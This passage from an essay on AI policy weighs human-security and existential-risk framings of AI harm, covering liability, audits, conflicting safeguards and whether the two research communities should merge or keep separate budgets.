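Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, works better for present harms. It compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, which may also prevent some disasters. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. For the largest dangers, liability works mostly by making companies pay for the smaller accidents that come first, or through a legal requirement to carry insurance. Liability also depends on proving the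 cause of a harm, which is very hard in cases like Facebook's role in Myanmar.

Even when both framings call for audits, a regulator that can afford only one team has to choose which kind to hire. An audit of a benefits system needs people who understand welfare law and can interview claimants, while an audit of a frontier model needs specialists in cyberattacks and biology and a secure place to run the tests. Other measures address only one framing's concerns, such as legal aid for people with wrongful debts or checks on synthetic DNA orders to stop engineered pathogens.

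Safeguards can also work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research finding that methods for reducing toxic language in AI models can bias them against marginalised groups. A developer who uses such a method may make the model safer for most users but less fair to some. Sharing tools also does not settle the larger disputes over surveillance, open models and the pace of development.

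### Should the two stay separate?

Human security could lose the most if the two framings were combined. The Dutch parents deserved their money back because the state had wronged them. If the case for helping them rested on the risk that such scandals could bring down civilisation, evidence that the Netherlands was stable would weaken it. Campaigners could also lose their audience, since the Americans who compared campaign messages about AI ranked those about existential risk last on average.

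People who warn of existential risk could lose what makes their warning distinct. If writers call every harm that might contribute to a collapse "existential", the word no longer distinguishes the dangers that would leave no second chance, and critics could call it vague, as Paris called human security.

Hobson and Corry's worry about exceptional powers over endless risks is also especially relevant to accumulative risk. If deepfakes, job losses and faulty refrigerators can all contribute to the end of civilisation, a government has a reason to control nearly everything. Kasirzadeh does not recommend this, and the network of specialised bodies she proposes would spread power more widely than a central authority would. But a government could accept her account of the risk without setting up that network.

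Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that separate communities also have practical advantages, such as being able to pursue independent lines of research. They add that some of the communities' disagreements are about values, so more evidence will not resolve them. An organisation may also borrow the other side's language as cover without changing what it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore argue only for joint work on shared problems, and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should merge.

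Joint work of that kind avoids most of these losses. One public office could take reports from benefit claimants and from AI laboratories, and use the same legal powers to demand records from both a tax authority and a frontier developer. It would still need separate budgets and tests of success. With a single budget, officials who take future generations into account could always justify moving money away from the claimants. If officials were judged by how many complaints they resolved, they would have little reason to prepare for a disaster that had not happened.
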